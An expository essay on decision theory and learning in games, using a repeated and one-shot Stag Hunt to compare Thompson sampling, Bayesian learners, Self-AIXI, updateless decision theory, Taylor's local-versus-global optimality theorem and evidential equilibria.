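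Thompson sampling avoids this trap by making the agent explore. William Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for choosing among options with unknown odds. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior instead of averaging over all of them, so a hypothesis with probability 0.2 comes up one time in five. It then acts as if that hypothesis were true, and draws again once the discounted weight of the remaining future has fallen to a chosen fraction of its value at the last draw. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a fraction of 1/2, that takes seven days. The fraction shrinks towards zero as the game goes on, so the time between draws grows.

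*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that, in any environment from a countable class, the expected gap between a Thompson-sampling agent's value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero. Bayes-optimal agents generally have no such guarantee. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* extends the result to games by treating the other players as part of each agent's environment. If the game and the other players' policies are computable with the oracle, each agent's hypotheses include this environment, so the probability that its policy is an approximate best response approaches 1. The agents don't need to know at the start that other players exist.

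Including the equilibrium result for fully informed players, there are three guarantees:

| Players | What they know at the start | What the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Informed optimal players | The game and everyone's strategies | A Nash equilibrium, including after histories that never occur |
| Bayesian players | Their own payoffs in a repeated game in which all acts are visible | Play that eventually resembles an approximate Nash equilibrium |
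| Thompson samplers | Only that their environment belongs to the class | Policies that are approximate best responses with probability approaching 1 |

In each case, some suitable policies are limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary program can approximate them, as it can the oracle. For both kinds of learner, the theorems don't limit how long convergence can take. If players discount by a factor of 0.9 per day, everything after the fiftieth day makes up about half a percent of the total weight, so convergence that late would barely affect how well the game went for them.

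### A repeated Stag Hunt

As an illustration with the usual payoffs, suppose first that Alice and Bob are short-sighted, so each maximises only today's payoff. Each treats the other's chance of hunting stag as a fixed unknown number, with all values equally likely at first. On the first day, each therefore gives the other a 1/2 probability of hunting stag, which is below the 3/4 threshold, so both hunt hare. After n such days, the probability has fallen to 1/(n + 2), which is 1/3 on the second day and 1/11 on the tenth. Their forecasts keep improving, but they continue to hunt hare and get 3 each day.

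Now suppose that both start out as confident as if they had already seen the other hunt stag three times. Each then assigns probability 4/5 to the other hunting stag, so hunting stag has an expected payoff of 3.2. Both hunt stag, and each day makes them more confident. If only Alice starts this way, she hunts stag alone once, her estimate drops to 2/3, and she then hunts hare, as Bob does. To get Bob to hunt stag, she would have to hunt stag alone for three days (if he hunts hare when indifferent) and still be willing to hunt stag on the fourth. She would need to start as confident as if she had already seen him hunt stag at least twelve times.

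These are the coin-toss beliefs that Nachbar used to show how players misjudge each other. The hunters' forecasts come true even though neither is tossing a coin. This fits Norman's observation that repeating the same act regardless of history eventually becomes optimal once players coordinate.

A patient player has a reason to experiment. Suppose that both have been hunting hare and that Alice, with a discount factor of 0.9, considers hunting stag once. The trial costs her 3, because Bob will still hunt hare today. If he reciprocates from tomorrow on, she gains 1 a day, which is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. If he doesn't, she goes back to hare. With r as the probability that he reciprocates, the trial is worthwhile when

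9r > 3, or r > 1/3.

With a discount factor of 0.99 the threshold drops to about 3 percent. At 0.75 or below, the trial can't bring a net gain even if Bob is certain to follow.

Alice can't learn r by waiting, because a Bob who would follow her and a Bob who never would both hunt hare as long as she does. If she starts with r = 0.2, she stays at 0.2 and never hunts stag, even if Bob is ready to follow. In that case, her strategy is not a best reply to his. But the outcome is still consistent with the theorem for Bayesian players, because their play is the same as that of two hunters who always hunt hare, and those two are in equilibrium.

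If Alice uses Thompson sampling with the same beliefs, then in about one draw out of five she acts on the hypothesis that Bob will follow. After ten draws, the chance that she still hasn't acted on it is 0.8¹⁰, about 11 percent. If Bob is ready to follow, they will probably be hunting stag before long.

Exploration can also destroy cooperation. Suppose Bob hunts stag until he first sees Alice hunt hare, and hunts hare forever after. If Alice samples a hypothesis under which hare is best and acts on it, she loses the stag for good. The optimality theorem still holds, because it compares her policy with the best one from the history she has reached, and from there the best policy is to hunt hare. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* also proves a limit on how fast an agent's total losses grow, but only by assuming that the agent can recover from mistakes.

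### Predicting oneself instead of planning

When Alice worked out the value of a trial, she assumed that she would keep hunting stag if Bob followed. Wyeth and colleagues also study an agent that has to predict its own later acts. This agent, Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. For each act available now, it forecasts its later acts as it would forecast another player's, rather than searching through all possible plans, and it picks the act with the highest expected value. In symbols, it maximises V(h, a), the value of act a after history h, where the agent's later acts come from ζ and everything else comes from a similar mixture over environments.

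Suppose Alice thinks that, if she hunts stag once and Bob reciprocates, she has only an even chance of continuing and will otherwise return to hare. A successful trial is then worth 4.5 instead of 9, so the threshold that r must exceed rises to 2/3. Doubt about Bob makes this threshold harder to reach.

Catt and colleagues assumed that the self-predicting policy belongs to the class of policies over which the agent makes its predictions, but they did not construct such a class. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the reflective-oracle class satisfies this assumption. They do not settle another of the original assumptions, about how the agent behaves off its usual path, so they have not shown that self-prediction always leads to the same behaviour as full planning.

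### What decides between Stag and Hare

A full grain of truth doesn't determine which equilibrium the hunters reach. Suppose two short-sighted hunters each give positive probability to every policy in the reflective-oracle class, and more than 1/4 to the policy of always hunting hare. Hare is then their best reply on the first day. Seeing the other hunt hare can't lower the probability of that policy, so they hunt hare forever. If another pair instead gives more than 3/4 to always hunting stag, they hunt stag forever by the same reasoning. Both pairs meet the theorem's conditions, and both could be using the same oracle.

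Patient hunters can get stuck at Hare too. With a discount factor of 0.9, a player who hunts stag loses at least 3 if the other always hunts hare. Against any other policy, hunting stag can gain at most 10, the discounted value of 1 a day starting today. If both hunters assign probability above 10/13 to the other always hunting hare, neither ever hunts stag.

None of the convergence theorems in these papers ranks one equilibrium above another. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* states that convergence does not imply cooperation between Thompson samplers in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because always defecting is also an equilibrium, and that the outcome depends on the priors and on the randomness of the policies. The same applies to the Stag Hunt.

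The theorems rule out some outcomes, such as Alice hunting stag alone forever while Bob takes his hare, since she would learn to predict him and stop. Wyeth and colleagues regard their result as a Bayesian justification of Nash equilibrium, and for that it is enough that the players reach some equilibrium. In the one-shot game, the oracle's answers determined whether the hunters caught a stag, but for learners this depends mainly on what they believed before the first hunt and what they were willing to try.

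## Choosing a whole policy: how updateless decision theory reaches Stag

The hunters in the repeated game could get stuck at Hare because each had to form beliefs about a separate player. Two copies of one program avoid this problem because they return the same output for the same input. An agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) can therefore compare policies for the pair and choose the best, which in the Stag Hunt is for both to hunt stag. This method is reliable between copies, but a player whose partner is not a copy needs another reason to trust the method.

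### From single acts to whole policies

The *Timeline of decision theory* dates Wei Dai's original proposal, UDT 1.0, to 13 August 2009, and notes that his post did not yet use the name. In that post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent's input X contains all its memories and sensory data. The agent has preferences about how certain other programs run, some of which call its own program, and it returns the output Y that maximises

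Σ P_Y(E) · U(E),

where E runs over the ways the other programs could run, P_Y(E) is the probability of E if the agent returns Y on input X, and U(E) is the utility of E. The probabilities come from what Wei Dai called a "mathematical intuition subroutine". He left its workings as an open problem.

UDT 1.0 leads two copies with the same input to Stag, as in the earlier game against an exact copy. In 2010, Wei Dai found that copies with different inputs are harder to coordinate. In his example, a powerful being called Omega copies you and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each copy chooses A or B without talking to the other, and each gets $10 if their choices differ. Copy 1 has to work out what choosing A would imply about copy 2's choice. If it implied that copy 2 also chose A, then by symmetry choosing B would imply that copy 2 chose B, and the copies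 could never win. If it implied that copy 2 chose B, then choosing B would imply that copy 2 chose A, and both options would look equally good. Copy 1 might then settle on A, but copy 2 would do the same by the same reasoning, and both would get nothing.

In a comment under *UDT1.01*, a post from 2024, Wei Dai quoted his explanation of the mistake. He had assumed that choosing the best act for each input would produce the best overall policy. UDT 1.1 drops this assumption, and the agent compares all four maps from numbers to letters before using its input. Two of them give both copies the same letter and pay nothing, while "A for 1, B for 2" and "B for 1, A for 2" pay $10 each. Both copies run the same program, so they break the tie in the same way, and each then looks up the letter for its own number.

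Some UDT 1.0 agents would also win Omega's game. If copy 1's mathematical intuition led it to believe that copy 2 would choose B, and copy 2's led it to believe that copy 1 would choose A, each would choose correctly and both beliefs would be true. But UDT 1.0 does not specify how the copies would form these beliefs, whereas UDT 1.1 reaches the answer by comparing the maps.

UDT 1.1 can be hard to compute because it has to compare so many policies. An agent that sees one of two signs each day for ten days, and picks one of two acts after each, must plan for 2,046 possible histories. That gives 2²⁰⁴⁶ policies, a number with 616 digits. *UDT1.01* points out another problem, which is that the prior must already contain a huge amount of information about how the world responds to each policy, with no explanation of where the agent got it. Neither problem arises in a single Stag Hunt with a known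 payoff table.

### Two games with buttons

The 2018 post *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* led to a long exchange about what UDT 1.1 adds to UDT 1.0. The post's author proposed two games in which Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons.

In the matching game, two players each win $100 if both press button 1 and $200 if both press button 2. If they press different buttons, they get nothing. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, so the players have the problem of choosing between two equilibria, as in the Stag Hunt, except that neither player has a safe option.

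In the instruction game, the experimenter tells each player which button to press, and the two instructions may differ. If both obey, both win $500. If only one obeys, both win $100, and if neither does, they get nothing. Obeying is better whatever the other player does, so this game has only one equilibrium.

In this formulation, both versions of UDT search for proofs. An agent using UDT 1.0 looks for provable statements of the form "if all my instances that receive this observation take this act, I get this utility". In the matching game, both players have the same observation, so the agent can prove that pressing 2 wins $200, and it presses 2. In the instruction game, an agent told to press 1 would need to prove that if everyone told to press 1 complies, the prize is $500. It can't, because the other player may have been told to press 2, and the statement doesn't cover what that player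 does.

UDT 1.1 solves the instruction game by comparing maps from instructions to buttons. Suppose the experimenter chooses each instruction with a separate fair coin toss. The map that always obeys wins $500, and the one that always disobeys wins nothing. Pressing the same button regardless of the instruction, whether 1 or 2, obeys by luck half the time and wins $175 on average. The agent therefore chooses to obey.

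A commenter asked why the instruction game needs UDT 1.1, since a player should obey unless she thinks that her obeying makes the other player less likely to obey. Let a be the probability that Bob obeys if Alice obeys, and b the probability that he obeys if she doesn't. Obeying gives her 100 + 400a dollars in expectation and disobeying gives her 100b. Since b is at most 1, disobeying never does better, even in the case the commenter excepted, and it ties only if Bob is certain to do the opposite of what she does. An agent that assigns probabilities instead of searching for proofs can therefore solve the game with UDT 1.0. The author acknowledged that the difference between the two versions might be less clear for such agents, and said that nobody could know until someone had formalised mathematical intuition.

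From the two games, the author concluded that UDT 1.1 makes more equilibria reachable but does not affect which one is selected. The commenter disagreed, citing a theorem by Jessica Taylor about the difference between improving single acts and improving whole policies.

### Taylor's theorem

Taylor's theorem appears in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (Taylor 2016). In a memoryless Cartesian environment, an agent passes through a series of states. In each state it makes an observation and acts, and the state and the act together determine the probabilities for the next state. The series stops at a final state, which has a utility. The agent has no memory, so its policy can depend only on its present observation. Several states may produce the same observation. "Cartesian" refers to the sharp boundary between the agent and its environment. If a predictor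 simulates the agent, for example, the model has to represent the simulation as a separate copy.

A policy is globally optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility from the start, and this is the policy that UDT 1.1 selects. Local optimality is a weaker condition. Given a policy, let F(s) be the expected number of times the agent will be in state s. Let Q(s, a) be the expected utility of taking act a once in state s and following the policy everywhere else. The policy is locally optimal if, for each observation, every act to which it gives positive probability maximises

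Σ F(s) · Q(s, a),

where the sum covers all the states that produce that observation.

This formula describes an agent that follows causal decision theory while uncertain where it is. The values of F(s) serve as self-locating probabilities, or how likely the agent thinks it is to be in each state now. They needn't add up to 1, because dividing them all by the same number doesn't change which act is best. Weighting states by how often they occur is called the self-indication assumption (SIA). Q is causal because it changes one act and holds the agent's other acts fixed, even those of a copy with the same observation.

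Taylor proves that every globally optimal policy is locally optimal. Suppose a policy is not locally optimal. Then for some observation it sometimes takes an act b when a different act a would score higher. If we move a small probability ε from b to a, the expected utility from the start changes by approximately

ε · Σ F(s) · (Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)),

because the agent meets the change each time it visits one of these states. This quantity is positive, so the original policy was not globally optimal. A commenter traced the result to a 1997 paper by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, which introduced a puzzle called the absent-minded driver.

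The driver passes two exits that look the same and can't remember at either one whether he has already passed the other. In the discussion of *CDT=EDT=UDT*, a 2019 post that builds on Taylor's theorem, Wei Dai used a variant of the puzzle to show how badly the converse fails. Taking the first exit is worth 1, taking the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. If the driver continues with probability c at each exit, his expected utility is

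(1 − c) · 1 + c(1 − c) · 0 + c² · 2 = 2c² − c + 1.

The best policy is to continue every time, which gives 2. But suppose the driver's policy is always to exit. He then knows he is at the first exit, since he never reaches the second. If he continued just this once, he would take the second exit and get 0 instead of 1. Always exiting is therefore locally optimal, although it gives only 1. Continuing with probability 1/4 is also locally optimal, and it gives even less, 7/8.

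Wei Dai thought this reasoning was obviously crazy, and pointed out that UDT 1.0 already avoids it. The driver observes the same thing at both exits, so changing what his program returns for that observation changes what he does at both. The driver therefore compares 2 with 1 and continues. The post originally equated UDT 1.0 with causal decision theory plus SIA, but its author added a correction crediting Wei Dai.

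Always exiting survives for the same reason that Hare survived the earlier self-ratification test. In both cases, the agent assumes that the rest of its behaviour, or its partner's, will stay the same, and under that assumption a single change only makes things worse.

### The Stag Hunt with one shared policy

Suppose that Alice and Bob are copies who share one policy and want to maximise their total payoff. They have the same observation, but their random draws are independent. The total is 8 if both hunt stag, 6 if both hunt hare, and 3 if only one hunts stag. If the policy hunts stag with probability p, the expected total is

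8p² + 3 · 2p(1 − p) + 6(1 − p)² = 8p² − 6p + 6.

We can find the locally optimal policies by holding one copy at p and letting the other change its act. Stag then gives an expected total of 8p + 3(1 − p) = 5p + 3, and Hare gives 3p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 3p. The two are equal at p = 3/8, with Stag better above that and Hare better below. The table includes the ordinary game's mixed equilibrium of 3/4 for comparison.

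| Shared probability of Stag | Expected total | Total if one copy switches to Stag for certain | Total if one copy switches to Hare for certain | Locally optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 | 6 | Yes |
| 3/8 | 4.875 | 4.875 | 4.875 | Yes |
| 3/4 | 6 | 6.75 | 3.75 | No |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 3 | Yes |

UDT selects p = 1, the only globally optimal policy. At p = 0, a causal decision theorist with Taylor's self-locating probabilities would keep hunting hare, because switching one copy to Stag lowers the total from 6 to 3. The policy p = 3/8 is locally optimal even though it gives the lowest total of any policy. The curve is flat at that point, so a small change in p in either direction has almost no effect on the total.

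The threshold of 3/8 is half the 3/4 for self-interested players, because a hunter who maximises the total also counts what she does for her partner. If her partner is hunting stag, switching from Hare to Stag raises her own payoff from 3 to 4 and her partner's from 0 to 4, so the total rises by 5. If her partner is hunting hare, the switch lowers her payoff by 3 and doesn't change her partner's. The self-interested hunter therefore switches when p > 3(1 − p), or p > 3/4. The hunter who maximises the total switches when 5p > 3(1 − p), or p > 3/8.

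With this lower threshold, Stag is risk dominant as well as payoff dominant. At even odds, Stag gives an expected total of 5.5, compared with 4.5 for Hare. But concern for the partner doesn't remove the equilibrium in which both hunt hare, because if one copy is certain the other will hunt hare, it gets the highest total by hunting hare too.

A self-interested agent choosing the shared policy would also select p = 1. The copies' positions are symmetrical, so each expects half the total payoff, and the policy that maximises the total also maximises each copy's share. The agent's concern for its copy affects the threshold for changing one act, but not which shared policy is best.

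### Whether UDT 1.1 selects an equilibrium

UDT 1.0 is enough for this version of the hunt because the copies have the same observation. In another version, one copy enters the wood from the north and the other from the south, and each sees which side it is on, so a policy can assign a different act to each side. Stag is a good choice for the northern copy only if the southern copy, which has a different input, also hunts stag. A proof-based UDT 1.0 agent can't prove a total for either act. One that relies on mathematical intuition might believe that the southern copy will hunt hare whatever happens in the north, and so choose Hare. If the southern copy believes the same about the northern copy, it also chooses Hare, and both beliefs are true.

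An agent using UDT 1.1 compares four maps. Stag on both sides gives a total of 8, Hare on both sides gives 6, and either map with Stag on only one side gives 3. The agent therefore chooses Stag for both. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, a 2019 post, describes the advantage of UDT 1.1 as ensuring that an agent "can hunt stag with itself".

Evidential decision theory falls between these cases. In a comment on Taylor's post, Caspar Oesterheld gave a corresponding result for an evidential agent that uses a different rule for self-locating probabilities, the self-sampling assumption (SSA). This rule divides the probability of each history equally among the agent's instances in it that have the present observation. The agent chooses the best response to each observation, holding its responses to all the others fixed. It therefore coordinates only copies that see the same thing.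 The probabilities of Stag that each theory allows are as follows.

| Theory | Both copies see the same thing | The copies see different sides of the wood |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with SIA | 0, 3/8 or 1 | 0, 3/8 or 1 |
| EDT with SSA | 1 | 0, 3/8 or 1 |
| UDT 1.0 | 1 | Depends on its mathematical intuition |
| UDT 1.1 | 1 | 1 |

In the exchange about the button games, the commenter argued that choosing a global policy amounts to choosing an equilibrium, because in Taylor's framework every optimal policy is an equilibrium among the agent's instances. The commenter also thought UDT 1.0 solves the matching game only by assuming that the players' acts are correlated, with no mechanism for arriving at that belief. The author replied that a game can have several equilibria that UDT 1.0 can reach, or a single one that it can't.

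These are separate problems, but the hunt from two sides of the wood contains both. It has two equilibria without randomising, both Stag and both Hare. UDT 1.1 picks the better one, so it does select an equilibrium, at least among the instances of a single agent.

### Partners that only resemble the agent

Taylor's theorem covers exact copies, including simulations. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, asked how far it extends to partners and predictors that depend on the agent in other ways. They begin with Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take a closed box alone or take both the box and a visible $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the box only if it predicted that the agent would take the box alone. An agent that follows CDT normally takes both, since its choice can't affect what is already in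 the box. But if it gives probability 1/2 to being a simulation that the predictor is running, its choice might determine what goes in the box, and taking only the closed box is worth $499,500 more in expectation.

The same method can represent looser resemblances. In one example from Cooper and colleagues, a woman's twin tends to act as she does but is more indecisive. They model the twin as running three simulations of the woman, then doing what most of the simulations do with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. They prove that such models can approximate any dependence in which a small change in the agent's policy changes the partner's only slightly. Where the dependence has sudden jumps, they find cases in which no reasonable theory of self-locating beliefs makes CDT compatible with the best policy.

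These results show that the best policy is compatible with CDT, but a locally optimal policy still may not be globally optimal. Other policies may also be compatible with CDT, as Hare was when the players were exact copies. The results also assume that the dependence between the players is known, but Alice may have no idea how Bob's policy depends on hers.

### Following the best joint policy alone

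*UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* proposes a way to do without copies. Suppose that all the players in a game have the same utility function, and take the joint policy with the highest expected utility. No player can gain by changing only their own part, because everyone would share the gain and the original joint policy would not have been the best. The best joint policy is therefore a Nash equilibrium. The author concludes that each player can follow their own part of it without assuming that the others use UDT.

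In a comment, the author restated the proposal as a rule that in a game where everyone has the same utility function, a player should follow the simplest Nash equilibrium that maximises everyone's expected utility, and keep to it no matter how their beliefs change during the game. Part of the appeal was that people could use this rule in real life. The author had long told people that nobody could do so with UDT, because its usual form requires detailed proofs about other people's minds. The new rule requires only partners who are "rational enough and have no incentive to cheat you".

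The Stag Hunt doesn't quite meet the condition, since each hunter cares about their own payoff. The post extends the idea to players with different utility functions, if some group of them can jointly secure the highest expected utility available to each. The author says UDT doesn't support this step but thinks it should be obvious. The Stag Hunt then qualifies, because both hunters get their highest possible payoff, 4, by hunting stag. The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't, because each player's highest payoff comes from defecting while the other cooperates, and they can't both do that. The author accepts this limit and describes the aim as finding the boundary between the problems decision theory can solve and those that belong to game theory.

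The commenter who cited Taylor's theorem objected that players who decide unilaterally on the basis of a Nash equilibrium may be in a poor one, and so "can fail stag hunt". Hunting hare together is an equilibrium too, so the equilibrium condition alone gives no reason to choose Stag over Hare. The author replied that the extended rule solves the Stag Hunt, and the commenter agreed. Players who follow the rule choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone, so two hunters who both follow it will catch the stag.

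That answer is enough if Bob follows the rule, but the rule was supposed to work for Alice without this assumption. If Bob hunts hare, she gets 0 instead of 3. The equilibrium property guarantees that Stag is her best reply if Bob does his part, but it gives her no reason to expect that he will. Another commenter made the same point about a puzzle in which a group of players must answer "yea" or "nay". If all the others have decided to say "yea", a player may do worse by giving the answer that UDT recommends. The commenter suggested saying that players are justified in assuming that the others use UDT, rather than that they don't need to assume it. The author accepted this wording, adding that the idea "keeps flip-flopping for me".

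Bob has no incentive to cheat Alice, since abandoning her would reduce his payoff from 4 to 3, but this gives her only limited reassurance. He may still hunt hare because he doubts that she will hunt stag, and her intention to hunt stag doesn't help if he can't see it. Suppose Bob follows the rule with probability r and otherwise hunts hare. Alice then does better by hunting stag only if r is above 3/4. If hunters who don't follow the rule still hunt stag half the time, she needs r + (1 − r)/2 > 3/4, so r must be above 1/2. The rule is good for Alice in a population where most people already use it or are inclined to hunt stag anyway.

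An updateless agent has an advantage when its partner can respond to its policy. If Bob can learn Alice's policy before he chooses, and plays his best reply, she can commit to Stag and he will join her. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* argues that this advantage disappears when both agents are updateless, because neither can react to the other. The post compares their situation to each writing a decision on a slip of paper without seeing the other's. If Alice's prior gives Bob a probability of 0.8 of hunting stag, she expects 3.2 from Stag and chooses it. If Bob's prior gives her only 0.5, he expects 2 from Stag and chooses Hare. Alice then gets nothing, even though each followed the best policy according to their own prior.

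Copies can't have this problem, because they have the same prior. Separate people often have similar beliefs too, which the post attributes to long experience of the same world. But agents who choose their policies from behind a veil of ignorance set that experience aside.

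## Treating one's own choice as evidence about the other player

When the hunters wrote their decisions on separate slips of paper, Alice had a single prior probability that Bob would hunt stag, and she used it to evaluate both of her acts. If she were an evidential agent, she would use two probabilities that Bob hunts stag, one given that she hunts stag and one given that she hunts hare. These can differ even though neither hunter influences the other, because if the two reason alike, her choice is evidence of his.

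In the Stag Hunt, Alice's choice depends only on s, the probability that Bob hunts stag given that she does. A hare is worth 3 to her whatever Bob does, so she hunts stag when s is above the usual threshold of 3/4.

### How similar the partner must be

Suppose that Bob is a copy of Alice with probability c and makes the same choice as she does. Otherwise he is a stranger who hunts stag half the time. Then

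s = c + (1 − c)/2,

which exceeds 3/4 when c is above 1/2. At c = 0.6, s is 0.8 and Stag is worth 3.2. At c = 0.4, s is 0.7 and Stag is worth only 2.8.

The sum is the same as for partners who follow the rule of playing the best joint policy, but those partners hunt stag whatever Alice does, while a copy hunts hare if she hunts hare. The difference matters to a causal agent, who uses the same probability that Bob hunts stag when evaluating both acts. Suppose c is 0.6 and Alice thinks she is equally likely to choose either act. Bob's overall probability of hunting stag is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, so she expects 2 from Stag and hunts hare. Under causal decision theory, she should hunt stag only if she is already more than 11/12 sure that she will.

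The threshold for c depends on how often strangers hunt stag. If they do so with probability b, an evidential agent hunts stag only if c + (1 − c)b > 3/4.

| Probability that a stranger hunts stag | Alice hunts stag if the probability of a copy is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3/4 |
| 1/4 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 7/10 | 1/6 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with Skyrms's payoffs, the threshold is 1/2 because cooperating gains 1 if the partner is a copy and loses 1 if the partner is a stranger, whether the stranger cooperates or defects. Hunting stag also gains 1 with a copy, but it loses 3 with a stranger who hunts hare. When strangers mostly hunt hare, hunting stag therefore requires more confidence that the partner is a copy than cooperating does.

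These calculations take s as given, but s is a belief about a situation that Alice's own reasoning helps create. Such beliefs may have more than one correct value.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

A belief is calibrated if it assigns the true probability. Some statements about an agent's own beliefs have no calibrated answer. For example, if a statement is true exactly when the agent gives it a probability below 1/2, every probability is wrong, much as every definite answer about the liar program was wrong.

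*When wishful thinking works*, a post whose author credits the idea to Scott Garrabrant, considers cases where the probability that a statement is true depends continuously on the agent's beliefs. If a statement's true probability is 1 − x/2 when the agent assigns it x, then the agent is calibrated at x = 2/3. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one calibrated set of beliefs in every such case, even when several statements depend on each other.

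There may also be several beliefs that are accurate once held. In the post's example, a patient takes a pill she knows is a placebo. She will recover if she expects to recover and stay ill if she expects to stay ill. Either belief would be accurate, so she can't use accuracy to choose between them. The post recommends the belief with the highest expected utility.

One objection is that the patient might do better still with an inaccurate belief. Suppose her chance of recovery is 0.3 + 0.3x when her confidence is x. The only calibrated confidence is 3/7, or about 0.43, but full confidence would raise her chance to 0.6. The post replies that she can't choose a belief for this reason. If she adopts full confidence because it leads to a chance of 0.6, then she really expects 0.6, and at that confidence her chance is only 0.48. Her reason for choosing the belief undermines it unless the belief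 is a fixed point. The reply works for an agent choosing its own beliefs, though a doctor could still help the patient by misleading her.

The same approach applies to acts if the agent does whatever it believes it will do. Every belief about its own act is then self-confirming, so choosing the best belief amounts to choosing the best act. The approach becomes more interesting when other players know what the agent believes.

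Suppose Alice believes she will hunt stag with probability x and acts accordingly, and Bob knows x and plays his best reply. If x is below 3/4, Bob hunts hare and Alice's expected payoff is 3(1 − x), which is at most 3. If x is above 3/4, Bob hunts stag and her expected payoff is 4x + 3(1 − x) = 3 + x. If x is exactly 3/4, Bob is indifferent and her expected payoff is at most 3.75. The best belief for Alice is therefore x = 1, which gives her 4.

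Bob's reply jumps at 3/4, so Brouwer's theorem, which requires continuity, doesn't apply directly. The post fills in such jumps and uses Kakutani's theorem, as in the existence proof for reflective oracles. For agents that know their own utilities only approximately, the post also adds a small random error to the chosen belief.

According to the post, a player who picks the best fixed point against a best-responding partner reaches the Nash equilibrium that is best for that player. If the player can make any act self-confirming, this is true in the Stag Hunt but not in every game. Suppose Alice gets 2 from Up and 1 from Down when Bob plays Left, and 4 from Up and 3 from Down when he plays Right. Bob's best reply to Up is Left, and his best reply to Down is Right. Up always gives Alice 1 more than Down, so the only Nash equilibrium gives her 2. But if she firmly believes that she will play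 Down, Bob plays Right and she gets 3. Her gain comes from committing first, which need not lead to an equilibrium.

The post describes the outcome as unclear when both players choose their best fixed point, because it depends on how each evaluates cases in which only one of them changes strategy. Its author expects them to reach a Nash equilibrium that no other outcome improves on for everyone. In the Stag Hunt this would be (Stag, Stag), where both players get the highest payoff in the table. Players with conflicting interests have no such obvious outcome. If there were two stags in different valleys, and Alice got a larger share in one valley and Bob in the other, their best fixed points would differ. A commenter added that the outcome also depends on whether the players share a source of randomness, which would let them take turns.

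### Equilibria with linked choices

Nash equilibrium treats the players' choices as independent. An evidential equilibrium instead uses one probability distribution over the cells of the payoff table. Every act a player takes with positive probability must have the highest expected payoff, given that the player takes it. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports, Al-Nowaihi and Dhami proposed evidential equilibria as a more accurate description of how people play. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued that his closely related dependency equilibria are rational as well.

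The definition fails for acts with probability zero. If both hunters are certain to hunt stag, the probability that Bob hunts stag given that Alice hunts hare is zero divided by zero. The solution is to approach certainty through a sequence of distributions in which every act has positive probability. Suppose both hunt stag with probability 1 − ε and both hunt hare with probability ε. For every positive ε, the probability that Bob hunts hare given that Alice does is 1, so it is also 1 in the limit as ε goes to zero, even though Alice then never hunts hare.

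Different series can have the same limit and still leave different beliefs behind. Take two that both approach certainty that both players hunt hare:

| Outcome | Series in which Bob ignores Alice | Series in which Bob matches Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | ε² | ε |
| Only Alice hunts stag | ε | ε² |
| Only Bob hunts stag | ε | ε² |
| Both hunt hare | the rest | the rest |
| s, as ε shrinks to zero | 0 | 1 |

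With the first series, Alice expects a payoff of 0 from Stag, so hunting hare is an equilibrium. With the second, she expects 4 from Stag, so hunting hare isn't an equilibrium. She predicts the same actual outcome in both cases.

The Stag Hunt's only evidential equilibria are both Stag, which gives each player 4, both Hare, which gives each player 3, and a family in which each hunter sometimes plays each act, which also gives each player 3. In this family, the two acts must have the same expected payoff, so s must be 3/4. If both hunt stag with probability a, then each hunts stag alone with probability a/3, and both hunt hare with probability 1 − 5a/3. So a can take any value above 0 and up to 3/5. The ordinary mixed equilibrium, where the choices are independent, has a = 9/16. At a = 3/5, the hunters never both hunt hare, but each hunts stag alone with probability 1/5.

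Linking the choices thus adds infinitely many equilibria to the Stag Hunt, none of them better than hunting hare. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it adds a valuable one, in which both players cooperate and get 2 because each believes that the other would match their choice. But mutual defection remains an equilibrium for players who believe that the other would defect anyway. The equilibrium condition permits both beliefs but does not specify how an agent would come to hold either.

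### Agents that predict themselves along with the world

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a team mostly from Google derives such beliefs from Bayesian learning. Its agents learn about themselves and their surroundings together. Each hypothesis is a whole "universe", which specifies how the agent acts as well as how everything else behaves, including the other players. If w(λ) is the prior weight of universe λ, the agent predicts with the average

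ρ = Σ w(λ) · λ,

and updates the weights on its own acts as well as on what it sees. To evaluate an act, it asks what ρ predicts given that it takes the act, and it plans for the highest expected total.

Suppose Alice considers two universes equally likely, one where both hunters hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. The hunters don't influence each other in either universe. But if Alice hunts stag, she must be in the first, so s is 1. The hunters' choices are linked through her uncertainty about which universe she is in.

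Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about everything else, so it learns nothing new about its partner from its own actions. The paper proves that its own agents behave like ordinary Bayesian players when their priors also keep these beliefs separate. In that case, their play in a repeated game approaches a Nash equilibrium, as Kalai and Lehrer found.

The paper measures the link between an agent's policy π and its environment ν by

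log [ w(λ) / (w(π) · w(ν)) ],

where λ is the universe that combines them. The measure is zero if the agent treats π and ν as unrelated. If Alice thinks that both policies in the simple example are equally likely and is sure that Bob is a copy, it is 1 bit. At c = 1/2 (with strangers who hunt stag half the time), the average over universes is only about 0.19 bits, yet this is exactly where she becomes indifferent between Stag and Hare.

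Two new kinds of equilibrium describe how these agents end up behaving. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent follows a policy that is best according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what happens. Its beliefs about acts that never happen come from a limit like the one above and need not be accurate.

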